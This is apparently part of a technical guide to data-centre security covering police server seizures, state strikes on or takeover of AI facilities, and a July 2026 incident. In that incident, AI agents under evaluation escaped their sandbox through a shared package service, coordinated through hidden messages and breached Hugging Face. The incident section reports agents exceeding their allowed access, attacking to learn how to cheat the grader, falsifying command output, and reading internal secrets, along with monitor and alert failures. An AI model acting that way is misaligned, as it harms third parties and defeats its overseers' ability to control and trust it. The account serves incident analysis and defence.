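5. Give an investigator a suspicious transfer made by a test account, and measure how long it takes to identify the account. Do this again with one host's clock set wrong.
6. Try to read last month's encrypted entries with every credential kept on the site. If any of them works, a captor could read the entries too.
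7. Ask the custodian to unlock one old hour while the site's own staff are out of reach, as they might be after a seizure.

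## The July 2026 intrusion from OpenAI's research systems into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had put the agents on its own machines, so they didn't need a stolen login there. They became unauthorised users by going further than their tasks allowed.

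The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that measure whether a model can exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's August technical report, each attempt ran in its own container, without direct internet access. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its public products.

The containers still needed software packages, which they got from an internal package service. Many workloads logged in to the service with the same credential, and it could fetch files from the internet for them. The service linked the containers, which were in effect tenants, and gave them a possible way out.

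### From the first alert to the discovery

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents on the package service |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service; around this time an internal team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the service |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads responders to an ExploitGym evaluation; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
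| 4–5 July | The service fails under heavy use; responders discover the unauthorised administrator access and take the service offline |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI rebuilds the service and removes the shared credential from new workloads |
| 7 July | Evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
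| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

### How far the agents got

At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 of the production servers that process datasets. They gained administrator-level access to one cluster and copied four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to controlling parts of several clusters. They also changed one private repository and proposed adding the change to Hugging Face's code, but nobody accepted it.

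*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary of Hugging Face's timeline, which lists about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The count starts two days before OpenAI's date for the break-in, probably because it includes the agents' preparations on another company's cloud. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected to hacking benchmarks.

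On 19 July, agents inside OpenAI read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI treats this as separate from the Hugging Face breach and says neither incident affected its customers' data.

### What Hugging Face and the outside reviewers add

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system but could not identify the model behind it. The company first tried to analyse the attack records with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. It then used an openly available model on its own machines. Other operators should have such a model ready before an incident.

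*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the review with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%, according to Greenblatt (2026), a summary of the review with the same title.

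METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Hugging Face had thought that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. The agents already had a way to produce the expected answers, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

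The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, too much text to read themselves. They used AI models for much of the analysis, though they call these models often unreliable. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the two models under investigation. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the review, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the text notes. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the compromise and the planned repairs, so the review doesn't confirm the figures for servers, repositories and secrets.

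The two reports also seem to conflict on whether agents tampered with the records. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified the output of a command. The falsifications METR saw were small tests and easy to spot, and OpenAI may mean a different set of logs.

### Why agents are unusual intruders

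Guo and Tomlinson classify autonomous agents as insiders, but these agents shared what they found with hundreds of others, while a human insider usually works alone or with a few accomplices.

Suppose that each of 1,200 agents has one chance in a thousand of finding a way out. If they can't communicate, about one of them will escape on average. If the first to succeed tells the others, the chance that all 1,200 can escape is

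1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 0.70, or 70%

The one-in-a-thousand rate is invented, but the example shows why separating the agents from each other matters as much as separating them from the internet. Limiting each agent's running time also restrains them less than it seems to, because some agents gave up their own chance of success to gather information for the rest.

Using many agents can also hide an attack. SANS, a security training organisation, notes that each of the agents' early probes fell below the threshold for escalation. An operator should therefore treat all the runs of one evaluation as a single user and add up their alerts.

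Impossible tasks made the problem worse. ExploitGym has 198 tasks (22% of the total) that no model has solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Removing them would probably have reduced the number of agents looking for a way out, but it wouldn't have been reliable protection, since any large set of tasks may contain a few that nobody knows are impossible.

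### Which protections would have mattered

The effects in this table are inferences. The last column gives the facts from OpenAI's report behind each one, if there are any.

| Protection | Likely effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A package service with no route to the internet | Prevents this escape | Agents got out through the service both before and after the rebuild |
| A separate credential for each run | Limits the damage | Agents used the shared credential to gain administrator rights in June, but escaped again after OpenAI removed it |
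| A virtual machine around each sandbox | Limits the damage | An agent that controlled its virtual machine still couldn't reach the internet until it used the package service |
| Narrow rights for Hugging Face's servers | Limits the damage | One agent with a server's temporary credential couldn't read the cluster's secrets |
| Alerts | Only revealed the intrusion, because staff let the evaluation continue | The alert of 27 June led responders to the right evaluation |
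| Access logs | Reveal the extent afterwards | Both companies reconstructed the events from logs |
| Customer checks | None | OpenAI knew exactly whose workloads these were |

A package service without an internet connection is the only technical measure in the table that would probably have stopped the attack by itself. Staff would load approved packages in advance, and the agents could only read them. Each run could also have its own copy, so that agents couldn't leave messages for each other. But a task would fail if staff forgot to load a package it needed, and missing files led agents to misuse the service in May.

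Isolation did work at Modal, a cloud company. Agents took over a container that one of Modal's customers had left open to the internet, then attacked Hugging Face from it. Modal says its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way", so the agents apparently got no further than that customer.

At Hugging Face, credentials were the bigger problem. On 10 July an agent found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. Once the agents could run code on Hugging Face's servers, they collected far more powerful credentials there. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that exposed service credentials enabled most of the intrusion from then on, and recommends giving credentials narrow rights and short lifetimes. Short lifetimes would have helped less than narrow rights here, because the agents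 needed only hours.

### Alerts that nobody acted on

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents. The clearest was an alert on 27 June. The responders saw that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but the evaluation continued. This may be because an alert about hacking is easy to dismiss when it comes from a hacking test.

The decision to resume on 7 July was probably the more serious mistake. By then, responders knew that agents had taken control of the package service, but the leaders of the response had not understood how much the agents were working together. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and restarted the evaluations, although an operator wouldn't normally let a human intruder back into a system after repairing it. OpenAI had trained some of these agents while the earlier message board and internet access existed,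 so they may have learned to look for both. The agents reached the internet again about 47 hours after the rebuilt service launched.

Stopping the evaluation on 27 June would have prevented the attack only if it had stayed off until OpenAI replaced the service. A pause of a few days would probably have ended the same way as the pause in July.

Hugging Face may have had a similar failure. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports that the company's security system connected the warning signs but failed to alert the on-call team. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't say this directly, but it describes an attack that spread over a weekend and says that, as one of the repairs, serious alerts now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

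On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. Agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, and responders began to stop the evaluation at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. A better rule than investigating first is to stop any workload that crosses a security boundary unless someone can show within a fixed time that the alert is false. Investigating first is reasonable when the suspect is one person who may be innocent, but it is a poor rule for hundreds of agents that work through the night, especially since an operator can restart an evaluation and loses only some computing time.

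### The changes at OpenAI

OpenAI has since adopted such a rule. Its on-call teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. If this rule had applied on 19 July, and the alert had taken another 30 minutes to reach the teams, the deadline would have been 13:03, well before the agents read the secrets.

The other main changes are these:

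- High-risk workloads must run in virtual machines and have no internet access, direct or indirect, beyond a cached service for specific tasks.
- Two independent layers of network controls surround them, and a workload can't change its own network limits.
- OpenAI removed the package service from the affected environment and is isolating, restricting or replacing other shared services.
- Automated monitors read the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, and page staff at any hour about the most severe cases.
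- Decoys inside the research systems raise an alarm when an agent touches them.

OpenAI claims that its expanded monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because METR found that the agents often wrote openly about their plans and tried to falsify their actions but not their reasoning. But OpenAI designed the monitoring after it knew what to look for, and no outsider has confirmed the claim. An earlier page might also have made little difference without the new rule about pausing, given what happened on 27 June.

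In preliminary tests, OpenAI also found that the instructions and software from its public products can make models more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. If each agent's chance of escape in the earlier example fell by a factor of 100, the chance of a mass escape would drop from 70% to 1.2%. This reduction doesn't apply to tests that deliberately run without those safeguards.

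The August report can't show whether the changes are enough. OpenAI was still developing several of them, including a tool to stop an evaluation across the whole company and an automatic shutdown if nobody answers a page. After any later escape, the changes can be judged by whether a second barrier held and how many minutes passed before someone stopped the run.

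## When police take servers that several customers share

Police who investigate one customer of a shared facility often can't act against that customer alone. If they take the customer's server, everyone else on it goes offline too. In April 2015, Ukraine's security service seized servers at four data centres of the hosting company NIC.ua to shut down five websites that it accused of spreading pro-Russian views. Almost 30,000 websites went down. Global Voices (2015) reports that the five targets soon resumed work.

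### Three kinds of order

Investigators can order an operator to hand over or preserve data, or they can seize the machines. A subpoena requires the operator to find and produce the data. Under a search warrant, the operator only has to let investigators in to identify and collect the evidence themselves, as the U.S. government's *Response of the United States to Emergency Motion for Protective Order* (2012) explains. They may copy data on the spot or remove the hardware.

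A preservation order stops the operator from deleting anything while investigators apply for permission to read it. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act lets them demand this for 90 days without a judge's approval, with an extension on request.

| Order | What the operator does | Effect on other tenants | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over data | Finds and copies one tenant's data | Almost none | Investigators depend on the operator's honesty and skill |
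| Preserve data | Freezes a copy and keeps it | Almost none | Investigators can't read anything yet |
| Physical removal | Opens the door | Everyone on the machine goes offline | May miss data stored elsewhere |

Removal works poorly in a modern cloud because a tenant's data isn't on any particular machine. Suppose that a tenant stores one terabyte, and the cloud cuts it into 250,000 pieces of four megabytes, keeps three copies of each, and scatters them at random over 1,000 drives. One drive holds about 750 of these pieces, or 0.3% of the tenant's data, mixed with pieces of everyone else's. If officers took half of the drives, they would get

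1 − 0.5^3 = 87.5%

of the pieces, and would still need the operator's index to put them together. They would also remove all three copies of 12.5% of every other tenant's pieces, which is enough to ruin most large files.

For a cloud whose customers share servers, it is best to use a preservation order, followed by an order to hand over the data. The operator can save a copy of the tenant's virtual disks without alerting the tenant or interrupting its work. Taking the hardware makes more sense when a tenant rents a whole machine with its own disks, as customers of GPU rental firms sometimes do. Even then, officers who unplug the machine lose whatever was in its memory.

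### Dallas and Virginia

On 2 April 2009 FBI agents with a search warrant raided Core IP Networks, which housed equipment for about 50 businesses in a Dallas data centre. They appear to have taken every server there (Miller, 2009, *FBI Seizes Servers at Dallas Data Center*). The customers reportedly included phone companies, and the loss affected the service that tells emergency operators where a caller is.

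Core IP's chief executive said that the FBI was investigating a customer that had already moved out, and that agents threatened to arrest customers who came for their equipment. He is the only source for both claims. The FBI told a local television station that restoring the affected companies' servers could take several days, and that it could work faster if those companies contacted it.

In June 2011 the FBI raided space that the Swiss host DigitalOne leased in Virginia. DigitalOne said that agents were supposed to take three servers but also took 59 unrelated ones, which they returned within 24 hours. The FBI declined to comment, so these figures come only from DigitalOne (Schwartz, 2011, *Are You Ready For An FBI Server Takedown?*).

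Getting the hardware back did not restore the service. DigitalOne's chief executive said that thirty-five hours later, the host's website and those of 120 other businesses were still offline. The company blamed damage to cable connections, modules and its backup system, and it had no backup at another location.

Customers independently confirmed that the raid hit bystanders. Curbed, a network of news sites, was offline all day, but the bookmarking site Pinboard kept running on a backup server, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI raid of DigitalOne Web hosting firm knocks out sites*. DigitalOne used very small servers and put many clients in each rack. Pinboard's founder wondered whether the agents knew they were taking more than one server.

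### Megaupload's servers

In January 2012 US authorities charged the file-sharing company Megaupload with crimes that included copyright infringement. It rented 1,103 servers in the United States and Canada from Carpathia Hosting, which held about 25 petabytes of data. Canadian police removed servers in Toronto. Nearly 570 servers were in Virginia, where US agents copied selected data and left the machines in place.

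Uninvolved Megaupload users still lost their files, even though the government used the narrower method. Megaupload had collapsed and Carpathia had ended its contract with Megaupload, so nobody was left to run the service. Eight days after the search, the government announced that it had finished and no longer controlled the servers.

Nobody then wanted to pay to keep the servers running. Carpathia Hosting said in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Emergency Motion for Protective Order* (2012) that it was spending about $9,000 a day to keep them powered and connected, and had spent nearly half a million dollars by the time it went to court in March. It couldn't read the data and could only delete it. But Megaupload wanted the data for its defence, film studios wanted it for possible lawsuits, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wanted users to get their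 files back. The government refused to take the servers and objected to letting Megaupload have them, partly because they might contain child abuse images.

In April 2012 the judge told everyone to negotiate, but more than three years later they still had no agreement. Storing the machines cost about $5,760 a month, according to the *Memorandum of Law in Support of Renewed Motion for Protective Order* (2015), in which QTS, Carpathia's new owner, asked permission to dispose of them.

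### The Dutch seizure of May 2026

On 18 May 2026 the Dutch financial crime agency FIOD arrested two men, searched data centres in Dronten and Schiphol-Rijk, and seized more than 800 servers. In this case the hosts themselves were the suspects. According to Help Net Security's *Authorities seize 800 servers used for cyberattacks and disinformation* (2026), FIOD alleges that a new Dutch company served as a front for a host under EU sanctions, and that a second firm supplied its internet connection. Press reports name the companies as WorkTitans, which traded as THE.Hosting, and MIRhosting. MIRhosting's founder denies supporting cybercrime or evading sanctions.

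THE.Hosting told customers that their data was permanently lost, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). Хакер's *Правоохранительные органы Нидерландов изъяли 800 серверов из-за нарушения санкций ЕС* (2026) reports that customers received a notice describing a technical incident that had destroyed infrastructure in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Austria. The host promised replacement servers and compensation, but some customers said they never got a new server or had trouble getting refunds.

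Only the host has claimed that the loss is permanent, and the claim deserves some suspicion. FIOD announced searches only in the Netherlands, which doesn't explain why machines in three other countries would be unrecoverable. About two weeks after the trouble began, THE.Hosting announced that it was closing and urged customers to retrieve any data they still had, according to a copy of the message in Habr's *The.Hosting — всё*. The loss affects customers in much the same way whether the police or the failing company caused it.

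The damage then spread to other hosts. On 2 June the data-centre owner nLighten cut the power to MIRhosting's racks without warning. Коммерсантъ's *Хостингу негде упасть* reports that at least 15,000 websites went down at one of the hosting companies that relied on those racks. An unnamed industry source told the newspaper that backups were in the same racks and could not be reached. The source thought nLighten wanted to limit its own risk. If so, nLighten took more customers offline as a precaution, without any further raid.

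### Why investigators take whole machines

The Dutch case shows the best reason for removing servers, because investigators can't trust an operator to help them when they suspect it of the crime. The operator could warn its customers, delete data or hand over an incomplete copy. Copying the data also leaves the machines running, so it doesn't stop an attack or deprive a sanctioned company of its equipment.

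Time is another reason. Copying Megaupload's 25 petabytes over a link of 10 gigabits a second would take

(25 × 10^15 × 8) ÷ 10^10 = 2 × 10^7 seconds

or about 231 days. Investigators must therefore choose what to copy, and they may choose badly if they don't yet know how the suspect organised the data. Deleted files and traces of an intruder can also survive on a disk outside the tenant's visible files, where an ordinary copy would miss them.

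Mixed customer data makes a server's removal easier to justify in court. Kenneth Dort, a lawyer Schwartz interviewed, said that if a host hasn't separated its customers' data, a seizure order will probably cover the shared machines, and the FBI would not be expected to download the data on site. He added that the FBI would have to promptly return what it didn't need.

These are good reasons to seize a suspect operator's machines or one tenant's dedicated server. They are much weaker for a shared host whose operator is cooperating and can show what belongs to whom.

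### What an operator can offer instead

An operator that wants to keep its machines needs dated records of which customer used which host, disk and network address. If Core IP's chief executive was right about the former customer, the agents could have used such records to see when that customer left and who used the equipment afterwards. The records would not have settled the matter, because a reused disk can still hold traces of earlier use.

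With a good register and separate storage for each tenant, the operator can make a specific offer:

1. Freeze the suspect's virtual disks and keep the copy where the suspect can't reach it.
2. Extract the suspect's entries from the access logs, leaving out other tenants.
3. Let an investigator watch the copying, and record a hash of each file so that both sides can later prove nothing has changed.
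4. If the investigators still want the machine, move the other tenants to another host first.

The last step, moving the other tenants, is possible with virtual machines. It is rarely possible with whole rented machines, but those have no other tenants to move. Investigators may refuse to allow it because it takes time and changes the contents of the host's memory. Both American raids began early in the morning, so the operator should have a lawyer and an engineer on call who have practised all four steps.

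Encryption limits what police learn about customers they aren't investigating. If each customer has its own key and the operator holds none of them, a seized drive reveals little about anyone's files, although logs on the same machine may still show who used it and when. If the operator holds the keys, a court may be able to order it to hand them over.

### Getting data back through the courts

Kyle Goodwin, who filmed sports events in Ohio, lost access to months of professional work when Megaupload closed. With EFF's help, he asked the court for his files. *Brief of Kyle Goodwin in Support of His Motion* bases the request on two American rules. Rule 41(g) of criminal procedure lets people who have lost property through a seizure ask for its return. Section 1963 of the federal criminal code lets outsiders claim property that the government wants to keep through forfeiture.

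Nobody admitted to holding Goodwin's files. According to TorrentFreak (2012), Goodwin argued that the government had taken control of users' data by searching Carpathia and seizing Megaupload's domain names, and had then abandoned that data. The government replied that it didn't have the servers and that users could sue Carpathia or bring another civil claim. It also pointed out that Megaupload's terms had warned users against keeping their only copy there.

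I find Goodwin's side more persuasive on fairness, because the government's action made the files unreachable regardless of who owned the disks. But the court had not ruled by October 2016, more than four years after he asked, and by then QTS had warned that many of the disks were likely to fail, according to TorrentFreak (2016).

A tenant should still act quickly, since the FBI's offer in Dallas suggests that a phone call may achieve more than a court motion. It helps to have the contract, the server's serial number and a short list of the most urgent files at hand. Compensation is less likely, and Dort thought customers have no claim against the FBI if the seizure was reasonable and within the order.

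### What a tenant should prepare

The tenant should take these steps in order, because the later ones are of little use without a copy to recover from.

1. **Keep a copy with another operator, preferably in another country.** A second site of the same operator isn't enough. American and Canadian police acted against Carpathia's sites in both countries on the same day, and THE.Hosting's customers reportedly lost servers in four. The tenant should also check that the two operators don't rent from the same landlord or depend on the same network provider. If the law keeps patient data in one country, a different operator there is the next best choice.
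2. **Hold the keys elsewhere.** As with a hostile operator, the copy is useless if its only key was in the building. The login for the domain name belongs with the keys, at a company that doesn't also host the site, because the tenant needs it to send users to the new machines. NIC.ua was Ukraine's largest domain registrar as well as a host.
3. **Agree on notice in the contract.** The operator should promise to report any order or raid that affects the tenant's machines as soon as the law allows, to name its landlord and network provider, and to refund unused time. DigitalOne's chief executive admitted that nobody had thought of a raid when the company wrote its service terms. A contract can't bind the police, and a bankrupt host may not pay, so the tenant should avoid paying far in advance.
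4. **Rehearse the move.** Someone other than the usual administrator should rebuild the service from the outside copy, without logging in to the old operator. THE.Hosting's control panel, billing system and support all stopped working within a day of the raid.

### A worked recovery

Suppose that a company trains a model on rented GPUs. It has a dataset of 40 terabytes, already copied to a second operator, and saves the unfinished model, two terabytes, to the same place every six hours. The link carries one gigabyte a second, so each upload takes about 0.6 hours. If police take the machines just before an upload finishes, the newest complete copy is

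6 + 0.6 = 6.6 hours

old. That is the most training the company can lose. The other times below are assumptions, apart from the copying, which follows from the speed of the link.

| Step | Hours |
|---|---|
| Notice the loss and decide to move | 4 |
| Rent replacement machines | 24 |
| Copy 42 terabytes to them | 11.7 |
| Install and test the software | 4 |
| Repeat the lost training | up to 6.6 |
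| Total | up to 50.3 |

Saving the model every hour would cut the total by only five hours, but with weekly backups the lost training alone could reach 169 hours. Copying the data into the new operator's storage while waiting for the machines would save 11.7 hours and cost very little. Reserving machines in advance would save more, but the company would have to pay for them even if it never needed them.

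Two days is a plausible target for a prepared tenant to restore service. After a Russian attack damaged a data centre in Kyiv on 23 September 2026, the hosting company ITLDC restored about 70% of its current virtual servers within two days and the rest within five, according to its own *UA2.IEV*. It used backups from separate storage because it couldn't reach the fast copies inside the building. ITLDC also had other sites, spare hardware and available engineers, which a host under investigation may not have. A tenant's rehearsal should therefore assume that the old operator gives no help.

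## When a state takes over, cuts off or attacks an AI data centre

Police raid a data centre to get evidence or stop a crime, but a government or an armed group may want to use the computing power itself or keep an enemy from using it. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three of Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. In June a letter from the US Commerce Department led the AI company Anthropic to switch off two of its models worldwide for almost three weeks. Nobody took over any machines in either case, so we have to judge takeovers and coups from how data centres work and who holds which powers.

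### Four different events

The state where a data centre stands has the widest legal powers over it. International law generally lets a state expropriate foreign property on its territory for a public purpose if it pays compensation. A government may not need to expropriate a data centre to influence how it is run. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that local law, even in a close ally, may let a government compel a company to disclose data or alter its operations. A host that controls the electricity supply and the engineers' visas can also put pressure on an operator without entering the building.

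The home state of the operator or the chip maker can't enter a data centre abroad, but it can order its own companies to stop running a service, shipping spare parts or sending updates. The machines stay in place but lose this outside support.

An enemy can damage the site without being able to use it. The law of armed conflict allows attacks only on military objectives, but a shared building may hold both a bank's records and an army's. According to Brookings, Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards targeted the Bahrain site because it supported US military and intelligence operations. Whether or not the claim is true, a tenant's building can become a target because of another tenant it doesn't know about.

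A faction that seizes the site in a coup has no legal right to it under the old constitution, but it may have soldiers, ministries and valid official passwords. The operator has to decide whose orders are lawful while armed people are in the building. Anyone abroad who holds keys to the site has to make the same decision, because both sides will claim to be the government.

| Event | Legal basis | What happens to the machines | Evidence |
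|---|---|---|---|
| The host state takes the site | Power over property and people on its territory | They keep running under new command | Reasoning from legal powers |
| The home state cuts off access | Export controls and power over its own companies | They stay in place but lose services, parts or updates | The US order of June 2026, which affected models |
| An enemy strikes | Only military objectives are lawful targets | They burn, flood or lose power | The Gulf strikes of March 2026 |
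| A faction seizes the site | None, unless it later wins recognition | They may keep running, with staff unsure whom to obey | Reasoning by analogy with a takeover |

### Whose laws reach the machines

A country that builds a data centre at home may still depend on a foreign company to run it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) collects public information on 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, representing about $360 billion of investment. Private, public and mixed ownership were about equally common. Because ownership is a poor guide to who runs the machines, the paper records the operator's nationality separately.

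| Operator's home country | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| The host country, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Another foreign country | 12% | Negligible | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies therefore run fewer than a fifth of the projects but about half of the capacity, if investment is a fair guide to capacity. Richardson and colleagues combine this with another estimate, that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States:

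0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76

The US government might therefore have a legal claim over 76% of the world's capacity. The figure would be 93% if American companies ran all the projects with no known operator. It could also be lower than 76%, because Chinese projects are often missing from public sources.

The numbers are also rough for other reasons. The team stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf states' large AI agreements with the United States in 2025. It searched for "sovereign compute projects", which may have favoured sites with government backing over ordinary commercial ones. It also counted some companies that mainly rent out space, such as Equinix, as operators. An order to such a landlord is much less targeted than an order to a cloud company, which can log in to the machines.

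A state can have a legal claim over a data centre without controlling it. If the US government ordered an American operator to stop serving a customer in Kenya, the result would depend on whether the company obeyed and whether Kenya let it. The United States has a second means of pressure because an American company designed the GPUs in every AI project for which the team could identify them.

### The strikes on Amazon's sites

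On 1 March, in response to a US-Israeli military campaign, Iranian drones directly hit two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates. Another landed close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage it. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) quotes AWS's description of structural damage, lost power and, in some places, water damage from fighting the fires.

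AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, separate clusters of one or more data centres that are meant to back each other up.

| Date in 2026 | Bahrain | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|
| March | One zone damaged; AWS advises customers to move elsewhere | Two sites hit |
| April | A second zone fails and the whole region goes offline | Disruption continues |
| 15 September | AWS gives up on data stored only in the region | AWS gives up on data stored only in one zone, and keeps working on the other two |

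By then, the region in Bahrain had been completely offline for about five months. AWS gave no date for restoring either region and said it would next report on Bahrain in early 2027. Accounts differ on the damage in the UAE. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, wrote in April that the strikes had taken out two of the three zones. But AWS treated all three as affected in its September update, according to Reuters' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

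Customers' outages were often much shorter, because most customers moved elsewhere before the losses became permanent. In Bahrain they had weeks to move, between the damage to the first zone in March and the failure of the second in April. Customers who waited for repairs lost everything they had stored only there. Customers therefore have good reason to leave a region after the first strike, even if the service still works.

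The strikes also disrupted services used by the general public. Christian lists outages at three large banks in the UAE, two payment companies and Careem, a ride and food delivery app.

### Why the backup zones failed together

Zones protect well against accidents because an accident in one building rarely affects the next. Suppose that each of three zones has a 1% chance of a long failure in a given year, and that the failures are independent. The chance of losing at least two zones is

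3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or 0.03%. Now add a 2% chance of a war in which the enemy hits at least two of them. The total rises to about 2%, nearly 70 times as high, and a stronger roof or a second generator hardly changes it. (Both rates are invented.) All the zones in a region lie within range of the same drones, and an enemy that wants to stop the service has a reason to hit several of them at once.

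AWS said that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". Customers were responsible for their own remote backups, as is usual in a cloud. Some couldn't legally make them, because banks, hospitals and public bodies in the region often have to keep their data inside the country. Using a second operator in the same country is a reasonable precaution against a police raid but doesn't help much against missiles. Christian expects that governments may have to change these laws to allow foreign backups. A sensible exception would allow only encrypted copies whose keys stay in the country, although the owner would then need a second copy of the keys somewhere safe.

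Reuters reports that the UAE is considering dispersed, underground and blast-resistant buildings for a large AI site. Dispersal suits services that answer users' requests, because each location can run its own copy of a model. But it slows large training runs, so a training cluster is likely to remain one big target. Because training can take place far from users, an operator can put the cluster in a safer country and place only the copies that serve users near the front line.

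Brookings doubts that hardening can reliably stop long campaigns with cheap drones, or attacks on the power supply outside the fence.

### The American order of June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a US government letter arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June, ordering the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

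The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dispute. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said that the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the method had found only minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find.

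On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the letter. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that a new filter now blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases. The Commerce Secretary's announcement, quoted by Gold (2026) in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, supports Anthropic's account that the controls were lifted.

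The legal basis remains doubtful. The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs an export licence. Such letters need no public consultation, and the government had used them before to block chip sales to China. Rozenshtein calls this the first use of export controls on access to an AI model. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from certain countries but applied to all foreign nationals. Users also never receive the model's weights, so it is doubtful that access counts as an export. One company sued over the order on 23 June. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the export control agency later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and didn't need to.

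The order affected software and every data centre kept its chips, but it still matters to operators because a home state could stop deliveries of chips and parts just as suddenly. The order also affected far more people than it named. An operator that can't separate its users by nationality, or by any other category a government might choose, has to either disobey or cut off everyone. Collecting passports from all users to avoid this would be a heavy burden, but a facility could at least keep government, domestic and foreign projects in groups that it can suspend separately.

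Customers had more trouble than the suspension of only two models suggests, because their software could call a suspended model without anyone choosing it. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to search their internal tools, sales systems and automatic fallback settings for such calls. A tenant can prepare by testing each important service with a model from another developer. An openly available model running on the tenant's own machines is slower to withdraw, because nobody has to keep granting access.

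### What a captor gets at once, and what takes time

A captor that takes a working site with 10,000 H100s can use any model already running there within minutes. As a rough rule, running a model takes two FLOP per weight for each token. A model with 500 billion weights then needs about 10^12 FLOP per token, and at a tenth of the chips' peak speed the site could produce

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.1 ÷ 10^12 = 10^6

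or a million tokens a second. Training a new model takes far longer. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes

10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds

or about 289 days.

| What the captor takes | When it becomes useful | What can prevent or delay this |
|---|---|---|
| Running models | At once | Someone switches them off first, and the keys are elsewhere |
| Stored weights, data and logs | At once, if readable | Encryption with keys elsewhere |
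| Chips, as goods to move or sell | Days or weeks | Size and weight; checks on where chips are |
| Capacity to train a large model | Months | Lack of staff, parts, updates or a valid licence |

Some chips are easier than others to remove from a seized data centre. Brookings notes that H100s are small enough to smuggle, while Cerebras's much larger chips are harder to steal.

The 289-day estimate holds only if the captor runs the site as well as its owner did. If the engineers leave and utilisation falls from 40% to 20%, the run takes 579 days. A lack of spare parts would delay the run less at first. If 2% of the chips failed each month (an invented rate) and nobody could replace them, the run would take about 321 days with the remaining chips at 40% utilisation. A broken network switch could be worse than many broken chips, because a training run depends on all of its connections.

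Losing software updates would take even longer to have an effect. A captor can patch Linux without anyone's help, but only NVIDIA can sign new firmware for its GPUs. The cluster would keep running on the old firmware, but known flaws would accumulate, and the original owner might use them to get back in.

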